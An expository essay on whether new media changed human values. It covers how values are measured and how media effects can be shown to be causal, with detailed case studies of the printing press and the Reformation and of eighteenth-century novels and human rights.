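# Did new communication technologies change human values? Evidence from print, radio, television, social media and chatbots

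## What counts as a change of values, and how a medium could be shown to have caused it

Print began to spread in the fifteenth century, followed much later by radio and television, and then by social media and AI chatbots. Historians, economists and psychologists have studied how each affected its users. They still disagree about whether a new medium changed what people hold to be right and important, or only what they did and what they thought their neighbours would accept.

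*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) found that women in rural India had fewer children within a few years of their villages getting television. Viewers may have come to care more about independence and less about tradition. Or perhaps their values stayed the same, but months of serials about small urban families convinced them that nobody now looks down on a woman with two children. Or the programmes may have told them about contraception and the jobs open to educated daughters, and they pursued their old aims by new means. Births would fall in all three cases, so we can't tell from the number of births which explanation is true.

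### Values, attitudes, norms and behaviour

A value, such as honesty, is a lasting standard of what is important or right that a person applies across many situations. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular object, group or practice. A perceived norm is a person's belief about what others do or approve of. Behaviour is what the person does. A man may prize family honour (a value), disapprove of divorce (an attitude), believe that his neighbours shun divorced women (a perceived norm) and refuse to take in a sister who has left her husband (behaviour). If he learns that the neighbours do not mind, he may take her in while still valuing family honour as much as before.

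The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires recur throughout this field, argues that people hold many values at once and rank them. Nearly every act serves some values at the expense of others. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition and benevolence but sacrifice some pleasure and independence. People choose according to the relative importance of the values involved, or their value priorities. Hardly anyone stops caring about safety or freedom altogether, so a change of values nearly always means a change in this order.

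Attitudes carry some information about values. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people responded to the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* reports that people who gave priority to conformity and tradition tended to disagree, while those who gave priority to hedonism or to universalism (concern for all people and for nature) tended to agree. But hedonism and universalism are different motives, and a person's agreement doesn't show which of them lies behind it. If the person's answer later changes, that doesn't show which value changed, or whether either did.

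### How researchers measure values

In the late 1960s, the American psychologist Milton Rokeach built the classic instrument for measuring values. He proposed that everyone shares the same 36 values, 18 end-states such as self-respect and 18 ways of behaving such as politeness, and that people differ only in how they rank them. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) sets out the theory. Respondents rank each set of 18 from most to least important. The great merit of ranking is that it forces them to trade values off against each other.

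Ranking also forces distinctions that may not exist. A respondent who cares equally about freedom and equality must still place one above the other, and may reverse them a month later for no reason. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, treats each answer as a value's real importance plus random error, so the error determines the order when two values are nearly tied. To test how much this matters, he used a survey in which Americans saw ten sets of three values, drawn from a list of five, and picked the most and least important in each. Every pair appeared three times. After the November 2006 election, the same people ranked all five values. Among the 812 who had completed every set, this simple ranking matched the repeated choices well. That is reassuring about Rokeach's method, although five familiar political values are much easier to rank than eighteen.

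Schwartz started from ten broad values and arranged them in a circle. Neighbours on the circle, such as power and achievement, are compatible, in that one act can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict. Two dimensions summarise the whole:

- openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity, tradition);
- self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence).

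Hedonism sits between openness and self-enhancement. The circle helps detect change because it predicts which values should rise or fall together. If security really becomes more important to people, tradition should rise with it and hedonism should fall, and Steinert cites several studies that found this pattern. If one value jumps while its neighbours don't change, the jump looks more like an effect of how the question was worded.

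Most people find abstract nouns hard to rate, so the later Schwartz questionnaires use short portraits of people instead. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives "It is important to her to have a good time" as an example for hedonism. Respondents mark how much the person described is like them. The European Social Survey has used a version with 21 portraits every two years since 2002. Analysts then subtract each respondent's average over all 21 answers from their score for each value, as GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends for comparing priorities. If someone marks every portrait one point higher than last time, the subtraction removes this shift in how they answer, which isn't a change in priorities. Because the questionnaire is short, its scores are noisy. Most of the ten values are measured with two portraits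 each, and the average reliability of the scores (a statistic that normally runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well answers about the same value agree) is only 0.57, which is tolerable for comparing thousands of people but poor for following one person.

Many surveys infer values from questions about current affairs. Schwartz warned against this in his proposal to the European Social Survey. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart classified people as "materialist" or "postmaterialist" by the goals they chose for their country, one of which was "fighting rising prices". When other researchers replaced that item with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The item on prices produced more materialists during inflation, and the item on jobs produced more during periods of unemployment. Heavy radio coverage of inflation could presumably also produce more materialists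 without changing anyone's deeper priorities.

Media research commonly uses two other kinds of measure. The first is moral-judgement items, in which respondents judge a practice or a case, such as whether a husband may ever beat his wife. Their answers may reflect a value, but also beliefs about the facts of the case or about what respectable people now say. The second is choices that require a real sacrifice, such as giving away a day's wages or keeping a daughter in school, which are harder to fake than survey answers. But these choices also depend on the prices and information people face, and an influential school of economists holds that only prices and information ever change.

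### The argument that tastes do not change

The best-known statement of this view is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), by two economists at the University of Chicago. It compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. It argues that an economist who explains a change in behaviour by a change in tastes has given up, and should instead keep looking for the price or income that changed.

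To make this work they redefined what people want. In their model a household does not want market goods for their own sake. It combines goods with time and skill to produce the things it does want, such as the enjoyment of music or social distinction. Its satisfaction is

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ)

where each Z is one of these home-made "commodities" and the function U never changes. Each Z has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce a little more of it. A person who listens to a lot of good music gets better at listening. An hour at the concert hall then yields more enjoyment, the shadow price of enjoyment falls, and the person goes more often. It looks like a growing love of music, but in the model only skill has grown.

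Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way. Let x be the quantity of a product, p its price, and g the amount of the commodity that a buyer believes each unit yields. The buyer then expects to get Z = g·x of the commodity, at a shadow price of p/g. If a coat costs 100 and buyers think it brings one unit of distinction, distinction costs 100 a unit. An advertisement that persuades them it brings two cuts the cost to 50, and they buy more coats although their tastes have not changed. The belief need not be true, since Stigler and Becker allow for knowledge "whether real or fancied". On this reading, television in the village would be a long advertisement for small families. The fact that the young changed fastest would not show that preferences had changed either. The young have more years in which to profit from learning new ways, while the old have already invested in skills that suited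 the old ones, so the two groups would respond differently even with identical preferences.

Stigler and Becker admit that the theory that tastes are fixed can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They acknowledge that the theory has difficulty with behaviour that stays the same while prices and incomes change, but they explain much of this by arguing that making new decisions takes effort, so keeping to a habit can be sensible. A sharper test would hold information and options constant. Two sets of villages could get the same clinic, school and leaflets, with only one set also getting a drama serial. If priorities shifted only where people watched the serial, even on matters it never touched, new information would be a strained explanation. A determined defender could still posit that the serial had built up some unobserved stock of skill or belief,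 but fixed tastes would then be a way of describing behaviour that no result could contradict.

The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Schwartz notes in his overview of the theory that people tend to give more importance to values they can readily attain and less to values they are blocked from pursuing. Workers whose jobs give them freedom of choice, for example, come to value self-direction more. The reverse is true of security and material well-being, which matter most to people who lack them. So a medium that altered only people's options might, after some years, alter their measured values as well. An economist would say that independence had become easier to attain, a psychologist would say that values had changed, and both could be describing the same villagers.

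### How an average can move when nobody changes

A society's values can also shift without any individual changing. Suppose that 70% of 400 old adults and 40% of 600 younger ones rank obedience above independence. That makes 280 + 240 = 520 people out of 1,000, or 52%. Twenty years later, the 400 have died and been replaced by 400 new adults, 20% of whom put obedience first. The 600 have kept their views, so the total is now 240 + 80 = 320, or 32%. Cohort replacement alone has lowered the share by 20 points. A pollster would have recorded the same drop if nobody had died and 200 of the original 520 had changed their minds.

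In general, when the population keeps its size,

change in average = (share replaced) × (newcomers − leavers) + (share staying) × (change among stayers).

In the example this is 0.4 × (20 − 70) + 0.6 × 0 = −20. If the stayers had also dropped from 40% to 30%, the total change would have been −26 points, six of them from changed minds. Only a study that follows the same people, or at least the same birth years, can separate the two terms.

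A medium may mainly affect the values of the young. Inglehart held that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards. If he was right, a three-year study of adults could find no effect even while the medium was changing the values of the next generation. Comparing old and young people at one time does not solve this problem, because ageing and family life push people towards security and tradition whatever they watched as children.

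### From correlation to cause

Villages with television differ from villages without it in many other ways. They may be richer or closer to a road, and wealth and roads can lower birth rates by themselves. Statisticians call this confounding, when a third factor influences both the exposure and the outcome, so that they move together. Values can also affect who gets television, if families already drawn to city life are the first to buy a set. Researchers can adjust for differences such as income and schooling, but only those they thought to measure.

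A natural experiment is a situation in which chance or geography, not the researcher, decided who was exposed to a medium. For example, a television transmitter may reach one valley but not the next. Researchers often compare changes in the two places instead of levels. If births per 100 women fall from 20 to 15 in the valley with a signal and from 21 to 19 in the valley without, the first valley's fall is larger by three. That difference is the effect of television only if births in both valleys would have changed by the same amount without it. Nobody can observe this directly, but similar trends in earlier years make it more believable.

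Geography often influences who watches without fully determining it. Some people behind the hill put up a tall aerial, and some on the plain never watch. The hill can still serve as an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects the outcome only through exposure. Suppose 60% of households on the plain watch and 20% behind the hill, and approval of arranged marriage is 46% on the plain and 50% behind the hill. Viewing is 40 points higher on the plain and approval is 4 points lower, so the estimated effect of watching is −4 / 0.4, or −10 points. This estimate applies only to people whose viewing depends on the terrain, and it is invalid if the hill affects approval in some other way, for example by keeping out teachers as well as signals.

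In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to use a medium or not at random, so any initial differences between the groups are due to chance. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, randomly assigned 200 American adults either to discuss a dilemma with an AI chatbot or to read a fixed AI-written text, and measured their value priorities before, just after and one task later. Priorities in the chatbot groups shifted towards personal concerns but had almost returned to their starting point by the last measurement. Randomisation deals with confounding better than any other design. However, a trial usually lasts minutes or weeks and treats people one at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on scale, such as any influence a mass medium has because people know that everyone else is watching.

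### Five questions for any case

Even a flawless study design shows only what caused the outcome the researchers measured. A perfect experiment on births would not rule out any of the three stories about the village. Any claim that a medium changed values therefore raises further questions.

1. Was a value measured, or was it an attitude, a perceived norm or an act?
2. Was the answer private? Interviewers often read survey questions aloud, and a viewer who has learned what educated people disapprove of may give the interviewer the educated answer.
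3. Did the change last? Finnish students gave more weight to security after the attacks of September 2001, but, as Steinert recounts, only briefly.
4. Did it extend beyond the topic of the message? Someone who has come to value equality more should judge differently in matters that the programme never mentioned.
5. Did costly behaviour follow, and can cheaper options or new information explain that behaviour just as well?

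## The printing press and the Protestant Reformation

Around 1450 the goldsmith Johann Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz. By 1500, printers had set up in 60 of the 100 largest cities in western and central Europe, and *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) puts the fall in book prices at 85%. In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at the University of Wittenberg, attacked the Catholic Church for selling indulgences, which promised buyers relief from the consequences of sin. His protest grew into the Reformation, the movement that ended the Church's religious monopoly in western Europe. Within three years Luther had written 30 works, which sold over 300,000 copies.

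Others had complained of the same abuses before Luther. The Bohemian preacher Jan Hus condemned indulgences, and the Church had him burned in 1415. The oldest reason for crediting print with Luther's success is that Hus had no press. But Luther also benefited from the Ottoman advance on central Europe, because the Catholic emperor needed his troops to stop it. *Causes and Consequences of the Protestant Reformation*, a survey of the field by Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016), cites an estimate by the economist Murat Iyigun that Ottoman conquests reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans by 25%. That gave Protestants time to establish themselves.

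### Eisenstein and her critics

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the broadest case for print's influence in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that print let scholars in distant cities work from identical copies of a text, compare them and correct them, so that knowledge accumulated instead of decaying as scribes copied it. According to Rubin (2011), a working-paper version of *Printing and Protestants*, she also thought print changed people's loyalties, because reading weakened the ties of the parish and let people quietly support causes that had no advocate nearby. If she was right, print could have changed what people cared about regardless of what the books said.

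Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often faulty or pirated, and that readers had no reason to trust a text just because it was printed. Printers, booksellers and scholars had to make print trustworthy through their reputations and the rules of their trade. On this view, Eisenstein was wrong to attribute that trustworthiness to the press itself.

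Robert Scribner, a social historian of the Reformation, pointed out that most Germans could not read. The historian Euan Cameron, whom Rubin quotes, thought literacy may not have exceeded 30% even in the most sophisticated towns and was probably closer to 5 or 10% elsewhere. People heard Reformation ideas in sermons, or listened while someone read a pamphlet aloud in an inn or a workshop. Luther expected this, and addressed one pamphlet to "all who read or hear this little book".

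Scribner's point bears more on how print might have spread the Reformation than on whether it did, because an eight-page pamphlet could supply a preacher with arguments for a whole congregation. But preachers had other sources too, since students could bring the new ideas home from university in person. A study of 457 towns by Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff, described by Becker and colleagues, found that towns that had sent more students to Wittenberg or Basel, both centres of reform, were more likely to turn Protestant.

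### Did towns with a press turn Protestant?

The economist Jared Rubin tested statistically whether printing helped the Reformation spread. He listed cities in central and western Europe and recorded whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In the simplest comparison, cities with a press were less likely to turn Protestant, contrary to the theory. Printers had settled in large towns and bishops' seats, where they could sell books, and the Church was one of their best customers. According to *Print and the Reformation*, half of all the books published between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons, liturgical books or devotional tracts.

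Rubin therefore adjusted for each city's size, trade and self-government, and for whether it had a university or a bishop. He also adjusted for its distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led the Swiss reformers. After these adjustments, cities with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11.0 points more likely in 1600. He found no significant difference in 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most.

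These adjustments could not include literacy before printing, because there are hardly any records of it. Much of the literate population was clergy, so a literate town might both attract a printer and resist reform. Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, assuming that it affected religion only through printing. Gutenberg's associates kept the alloy for their metal type secret, and as they left to open their own shops, printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles. Wittenberg was about 250 miles away, so a town near Mainz was not especially near Luther. Using this method, Rubin estimated in the working paper that a press made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600.

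*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), the published article, gives a headline figure of at least 29 points, down from 52.1 in the working paper. The figure is lower because it is for 1600, while the working paper's was for 1530, and the two versions' results for 1600 agree.

The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Using distance from Mainz as an instrument raises the estimate for 1560 from 9.4 to 43.6 points. Rubin attributes the difference to the hidden influence of the clergy, which would have to be very strong to explain it. Distance from Mainz may also be linked to the Reformation for reasons unrelated to printing. Boerner and colleagues found that towns closer to Mainz were more often self-governing, and self-governing cities were readier to accept the Reformation. They and Rubin adjust for self-government, but a yes-or-no measure can miss much of a town's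 real independence. The estimates also depend on the statistical model. Rubin notes in the working paper that an alternative model gave weaker results, including a negative but statistically insignificant estimate for 1600. In another draft of *Printing and Protestants*, he counted every city in the Holy Roman Empire within ten miles of a press as exposed, and the estimate for 1600 was 57.4 points.

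To study why some towns got presses, Boerner and colleagues looked at public mechanical clocks, which had spread through Europe since the late thirteenth century. Smiths built many of the clocks, and their metalworking skills were also useful for making and repairing presses. Across 764 cities, those with a clock by 1450 were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. The estimate uses past solar eclipses as an instrumental variable for clocks, on the theory that repeated eclipses stirred interest in astronomical instruments, from which clocks developed.

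Towns with skilled craftsmen and a taste for novelty might have welcomed both printing and Luther, even if the press itself had no effect. Such towns would also have been more likely to have clocks, so clocks should predict Protestantism too. In the main model they did for 1560 and 1600, but the association disappeared in a simpler model, so Boerner and colleagues decline to call it causal. The effect of the press remained after they took clocks into account.

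| Estimated effect of a press by 1500, in percentage points | Protestant by 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, adjusting for city characteristics | not significant | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Rubin, using distance from Mainz | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |
| Boerner and colleagues, adding clocks | 33 | 42 | 36 |

The last two rows are less independent than they look, because Boerner and colleagues used Rubin's data on presses and religion and his instrument, distance from Mainz. The instrument failed in their smaller sample of 126 German-speaking cities because towns nearer Mainz were no more likely to have a press. Rubin also found that the link between print and Protestantism weakened steadily after 1530, and he took this as a sign that print mattered most at the start. The later study did not find this decline.

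Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold studied more than 190 German-speaking cities, 55 of which had printing before 1517. They identified the firm behind each surviving book and pamphlet and classified authors as Protestant or Catholic. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a column republished by Naked Capitalism, they report that cities with more printing firms on the eve of the Reformation later produced more Protestant material, even among cities with similar earlier output. These cities were also more likely to adopt the Reformation. Competition among printers mattered most in towns ruled by princes, where a lone printer had good reason to avoid offending the ruler. In self-governing cities, ideas circulated fairly freely even without it.

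The press produced this result, though more through printing as a business than through the machine itself, which is close to what Johns had argued. Evidence from France points the same way. *Reformation and the Book* (2004) finds that French printing differed from the German pattern in almost every respect, and questions whether print had any natural affinity with Protestantism. The Reformation also influenced printing. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran conclude that it did much to move printing and schooling in the Holy Roman Empire from Latin into the vernacular. Some of the apparent effect of print on religion in later decades may therefore reflect the Reformation's influence on printing.

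### Who decided that a city was Protestant

All these estimates concern a city's official religion, which townspeople seldom chose themselves. In many places a prince chose it. *Adopting a New Religion* (Cantoni 2012) compared 119 German territories and found that the type of ruler and the size of the territory strongly predicted the choice. Territories ruled by churchmen, for example, were less likely to become Protestant. Neighbours' choices also mattered. According to the survey's summary, a prince became 17 percentage points more likely to adopt the Reformation when the share of his neighbours who had done so rose by one standard deviation. Defying a Catholic emperor was safer when other princes did it too. Princes could also take over the Church's property, and Becker and colleagues note that they sometimes imposed or rejected the new faith against their subjects' wishes.

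Frederick the Wise of Saxony protected Luther and refused to hand him over to Rome, yet he seems to have remained a devout Catholic and owned an enormous collection of relics. He wanted to keep the pope out of his territory. His support was decisive for the movement, but it is not evidence that he shared its beliefs.

In the self-governing cities, adoption is better evidence of what people thought. Fifty of the 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation at least for a time, often after preachers had won over guildsmen and burghers. City councils then appointed sympathetic preachers. Some councillors did so because they wanted Church wealth, and others because the crowd pressured them. Luther also had many supporters in some towns that stayed Catholic, so a town's official religion can overstate or understate its residents' conviction.

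In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg gave rulers in much of the Holy Roman Empire the right to decide their subjects' religion. A city's status in 1600 is therefore weaker evidence of its people's convictions than its status in 1530, but the main published result is for 1600, and the 1530 estimate is among the least stable. Towns under the same ruler also can't be treated as independent cases, because one prince's decision could convert twenty of them. When Boerner and colleagues allowed for similarities among towns in the same territory, their results for 1560 and 1600 were no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

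Even a sincere convert may not have changed his values. Luther taught that salvation came through faith and could not be bought. A man who believed him might want salvation as much as before, and rank obedience, charity and family in the same order, but have a new belief about how to be saved. The economists Robert Ekelund, Robert Hébert and Robert Tollison describe the Reformation as the arrival of a rival supplier offering a cheaper path to salvation. Like Stigler and Becker, they explain the change in behavior by a change in price, with tastes staying fixed. There are no surveys of values from sixteenth-century Germany, so researchers have looked at what people did with their careers and money, and at how their descendants vote.

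### Graduates and builders

*Religious Competition and Reallocation* (2018), by Davide Cantoni, Jeremiah Dittmar and Noam Yuchtman, compares how careers and construction changed in Protestant and Catholic areas from before the Reformation to after it. It uses the records of roughly 30,000 people, including university registers and biographies. Students at Protestant universities moved away from theology towards subjects such as law, and more graduates took secular jobs. Construction also shifted from churches towards secular buildings, especially for administration.

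The reformers wanted religion to matter more, and the timing of this shift suggests a simpler cause than society coming to care less about it. Protestant rulers closed monasteries and seized their wealth. As Becker and colleagues explain, a theology degree then became a riskier investment, so a student with quite traditional values might sensibly choose law. Rulers with new money and more to administer had reason to build offices. Choosing a career or constructing a building is a major commitment, but here the prices and opportunities had changed as well.

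Protestantism and the rulers who adopted it produced this result. Printed books circulated among both Protestants and Catholics, so the press cannot easily explain why students from the two groups made different choices. At most, the press contributed indirectly by helping to make some of these places Protestant.

### A religious border in western Switzerland

The best evidence on values comes from votes held more than four centuries after the Reformation. In the sixteenth century, the city republics of Fribourg and Berne divided a fairly uniform region of western Switzerland. Fribourg kept its part Catholic, while Berne made its part Protestant. In *Beyond Work Ethic*, Basten and Betz (2013) compared how municipalities near the old border voted in national referendums from the 1980s to the 2000s. If voting changes abruptly at the border while wealth and landscape change gradually, the likely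 cause is something that also changes at the border.

Neither side is entirely one faith today, so Basten and Betz divided the jump in voting by the jump in the share of Protestants, as in the earlier example of the hill and the television signal. They estimate that Protestantism reduced support for more leisure by 14 percentage points, for redistribution by 5 and for government intervention in the economy by 7. In their 2012 working paper, the estimates were 12, 7 and 6 points. The leisure result has therefore been fairly stable, but the other two effects are small enough that it is uncertain which is larger.

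A vote on working hours expresses an attitude to one policy. But these votes were secret, and they covered several subjects on which Protestants leaned towards work and self-reliance. We would expect this pattern if values differed, but it could also come from differences in schools, cantonal governments or economic interests, which have had centuries to diverge. Some of the gap might also reflect current advice from churches. Stadelmann and Portman (2013), in *The Power of Religious Organizations in Human Decision Processes*, found that Swiss voters committed to a church were more likely to follow its public recommendations on referendums.

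Other evidence fits the idea of a Protestant work ethic, which the sociologist Max Weber made famous in 1905. Jörg Spenkuch, cited by Becker and colleagues, estimated that Protestantism leads Germans today to work about four hours more a week. But working hours also depend on the jobs and wages available. A survey of 150,000 people gives closer evidence of what people care about, because it asked how satisfied they were with life. The drop in satisfaction associated with unemployment was about 40% larger for Protestants than for others, although this is only a correlation. Some of the ethic may be older than Protestantism. Cistercian monks had preached hard work and thrift for centuries before Luther, and the English areas where they settled grew faster long afterwards.

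If the Swiss result does reflect values, it shows an effect of Protestantism rather than of printing. Berne's subjects became Protestant because their government decided for them, not because they had read more pamphlets than their neighbours, and this is why the border works as a natural experiment. A religion imposed this way could still affect values eventually, even where few people were convinced at first, since later generations grew up with the new church.

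The press affected attitudes to leisure at most indirectly, by helping to spread Protestantism. If a press made a city 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant, and Protestantism lowered support for more leisure by 14 points, then a press lowered that support by 0.29 × 14, or about 4 points. This rough estimate assumes that German trading cities and Swiss villages responded alike, and that the early advantage of having a press lasted for centuries, even though presses soon spread to many other towns.

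## Novels and the rise of human rights in the eighteenth century

In the Bill of Rights of 1689, English politicians claimed ancient liberties for the English. In 1776 the American Declaration of Independence called it self-evident that all men are created equal and have rights they cannot lose. The French National Assembly made a similar claim in 1789. The historian Lynn Hunt (2007), in *Inventing Human Rights*, asks how so many people came to find this obvious, and gives much of the credit to novels.

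Hunt argues that novels written as letters drew readers into the feelings of people of another rank or the other sex. In her account, readers got better at imagining that strangers had inner lives like their own. Equal rights for everyone then seemed obvious to them, and the torture that courts had ordered for centuries began to disgust them. If Hunt is right, the experience of reading books changed values much more directly than the press did by way of a new church.

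### Weeping for Julie

Hunt concentrates on three best-sellers. In *Pamela* (1740), by the English printer Samuel Richardson, a servant girl resists her employer's advances until he marries her. The heroine of Richardson's *Clarissa* (1747–48) escapes a suitor her family has chosen by running off with another man, who drugs and rapes her, and she later dies. In *Julie* (1761), by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a young woman gives up the tutor she loves because her father wants her to marry someone else. All three novels are told through the characters' letters to one another rather than by an ordinary narrator.

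*Pamela* went through five printings in under a year, and publishers brought out 115 French editions of *Julie* by 1800. Readers wrote to Richardson and Rousseau about how deeply the novels had moved them. A retired officer told Rousseau that he had never wept such delicious tears as at Julie's death. Charles-Joseph Panckoucke, later a well-known publisher, wrote that he had felt "the purity of Julie's emotions" pass through his heart. Hunt stresses that these men identified with the heroine more than with her lover or her husband. When Richardson died, the French writer Denis Diderot recalled that in a few hours of reading Richardson he had gone through more situations than a long life could offer.

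These letters are good evidence that the enthusiasts who wrote to authors identified with the characters, but much weaker evidence that anyone treated real people differently afterwards. Hunt repeats an anecdote about a Madame Duchâtelet, who undressed in front of her servants because she did not consider it proven that valets were men. To tell whether novels changed such behaviour, we would need to know whether women like her became more embarrassed to undress in front of servants after reading *Pamela*, and nobody recorded that.

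Contemporaries believed that novels affected conduct, but they disagreed about whether the effect was good or bad. In 1792 an English critic blamed novels for prostitution and adultery. Thomas Jefferson thought that good fiction made readers want to do charitable acts, and in 1771 he recommended Richardson and Rousseau to a relative. Five years later he drafted the Declaration of Independence. Jefferson is Hunt's closest example of a single person who connects the novels to human rights. However, the reading he recommended also included philosophy, law and history, and he continued to own slaves.

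### The torture of Jean Calas

In 1762 a court in Toulouse convicted Jean Calas, a Protestant aged 64, of murdering his son to stop him becoming a Catholic. Officials stretched Calas with pulleys and forced water down his throat to make him name accomplices. Then the executioner broke him on the wheel, crushing his limbs with an iron rod. Voltaire, the most famous writer in France, took up the case within months. The judges' religious bigotry enraged him, but he did not object to the torture. Hunt found that he never used the word "torture" in his first writings on Calas.

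Voltaire first denounced judicial torture in 1766, and in 1769 he added an article against it to his *Philosophical Dictionary*. He was in his seventies by then, so cohort replacement cannot explain his change of mind. Sweden abolished judicial torture in 1772, and Austria and Bohemia followed in 1776. The French crown ended torture to extract confessions in 1780 and, provisionally, torture to obtain accomplices' names in 1788. In 1789, abuses in the criminal code were among the most common complaints in the lists of grievances that the French drew up for the Estates-General, the national assembly summoned by the king.

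Novels explain the abolition of torture less well than they explain why readers wept. Voltaire called Rousseau's *Julie* "this miserable trash". During the Calas affair he was eagerly reading *An Essay on Crimes and Punishments* (1764), in which the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that torture lets strong criminals escape and condemns weak innocents. Voltaire also argued that other countries had abolished torture successfully, and that foreigners were wrong to think the French civilised while they kept it. These arguments appeal to facts and reputation as well as compassion. As an absolute monarch, Frederick the Great didn't need a more sensitive public to abolish torture in Prussia, and he did so in 1754, before either *Julie* or Beccaria's essay appeared.

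Hunt bases this part of her case on more than novels. She thinks people had also come to see each body as separate and private, as they began to use handkerchiefs, sleep in their own beds and commission portraits of themselves. But the influence of fiction is easy to see in a 251-page brief that the magistrate Charles-Marguerite Dupaty published in 1786 for three men sentenced to be broken on the wheel. He described visiting them in prison, let them describe their swollen and gangrenous limbs in their own voices, and ended the scene in tears. He evidently expected readers to respond to the convicts as they had responded to Clarissa. The high court in Paris had the brief burned, and the court's spokesman complained that it read like a novel.

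### Other causes and other dates

Hunt concedes that it is hard to prove or measure how reading affected people in the eighteenth century. Nobody could assign *Pamela* to some villages and a different book to others, as researchers later did with radio drama in Rwanda. Her case therefore relies heavily on timing. The three novels came out shortly before the phrase "rights of man" caught on in France in the 1760s, and novels written as letters flourished until the 1780s.

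Many other things changed in the same decades, including theatre and painting. In the London Review of Books, the historian David Bell pointed out that actors stopped addressing the audience and began to play scenes as if nobody were watching, while painters showed people absorbed in what they were doing. These changes could have encouraged the same identification as novels. Bell also suspected that the decline of the Christian doctrine of sin was a deeper cause, since people who regarded humans as wretched sinners would hardly have found it self-evident that humans had many natural rights.

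Hunt's argument also fits poorly with the evidence on who read novels. The American Prospect objected that Americans of the revolutionary period were not avid novel readers, yet held many of the same ideas as the French. Hunt does report that *Robinson Crusoe* was among the best-selling books in the colonies in 1775, but its story of a man alone on an island is better suited to teaching self-reliance than sympathy. In France, peasants made up as much as 80% of the population and seldom read novels, if they could read at all. Bell found a speech on equal rights delivered in the local dialect to National Guardsmen in Toulouse in 1790, who had probably never read *Julie*. The leaders of the counter-revolution certainly read novels, yet they fought against the rights of man.

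The exclusion of women is another difficulty for Hunt's argument. All three novels have heroines, but Bronwyn Leebaw (2008), reviewing *Inventing Human Rights*, notes that the expansion of rights left women out, and that the revolutionaries guillotined Olympe de Gouges, who had demanded rights for them. The French government gave equal rights to Jews in 1791 and abolished slavery in 1794, so the people who gained were not the ones readers had wept over. Hunt argues that men still saw women as dependants of their fathers or husbands, and so as incapable of political independence. That is plausible, but it means that empathy was not enough, because who got rights depended on beliefs about who could govern themselves.

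The historian Samuel Moyn, writing in The Nation, doubted that sympathy and rights were closely connected. Talk of rights came from ancient Stoicism, Christian natural law and seventeenth-century theories of the social contract. Sympathy for suffering bodies does not explain why the revolutionaries also wanted to protect property and free speech. It could even justify killing, as when petitioners from Paris during the French Revolution urged the National Convention to be inhuman "out of pity and love of humanity". Moyn dates human rights in today's sense to the 1970s, when dissidents in eastern Europe took up the phrase and an international movement grew around it.

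Moyn and Hunt disagree partly because they define human rights differently. Moyn means a movement that defends people across borders against their own governments, and nothing like it existed in 1789. Hunt means the belief that all humans have equal rights simply because they are human, which educated people did begin to treat as obvious in the period she studies. Moyn's point about separate origins is more damaging to Hunt's argument, because it implies that novels at most widened an older tradition.

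### Experiments on reading fiction

Psychologists have tested one step of Hunt's argument, that reading fiction makes people better at understanding others. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading literary fiction improved mentalising, the ability to work out what other people think and feel (summarised in Pino and Mazza, 2016). A common measure of mentalising is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people identify someone's mental state from the eyes alone. In *The Use of "Literary Fiction" to Promote Mentalizing Ability*, Pino and Mazza randomly assigned 214 people to read a book of literary fiction, nonfiction or science fiction, and tested them before and after. They also found better mentalising in the group that read literary fiction.

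Other researchers could not reproduce the result reliably. *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Chang, 2026) reviews several studies, including a Dutch replication with 160 participants that found no reliable improvement and a German experiment with 224 that found no difference between groups. Three American replications, with between 381 and 478 people each, produced small and inconsistent effects. Chang notes that the weak results tend to come from recent studies that were large or preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to an analysis before seeing the data. Such studies are usually more trustworthy.

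Chang then combined 14 results from 12 studies and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the reading group would do better than about 59% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. The effect was 0.27 in experiments on mentalising and 0.19 for helpful behaviour. The average probably slightly overstates the effect of reading, because it includes correlational studies, in which empathetic people may simply read more fiction.

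We can't infer from a small effect in a laboratory how strongly novels affected Richardson's readers. Many experiments use a short story or a passage from a novel, while *Clarissa* filled seven volumes of 300 to 400 pages or more. One Dutch study in Chang's review found that empathy rose only in readers who were deeply immersed, as Hunt's letter-writers plainly were. Months of such reading might have a larger effect than an hour in a laboratory, though no experiment has shown this.

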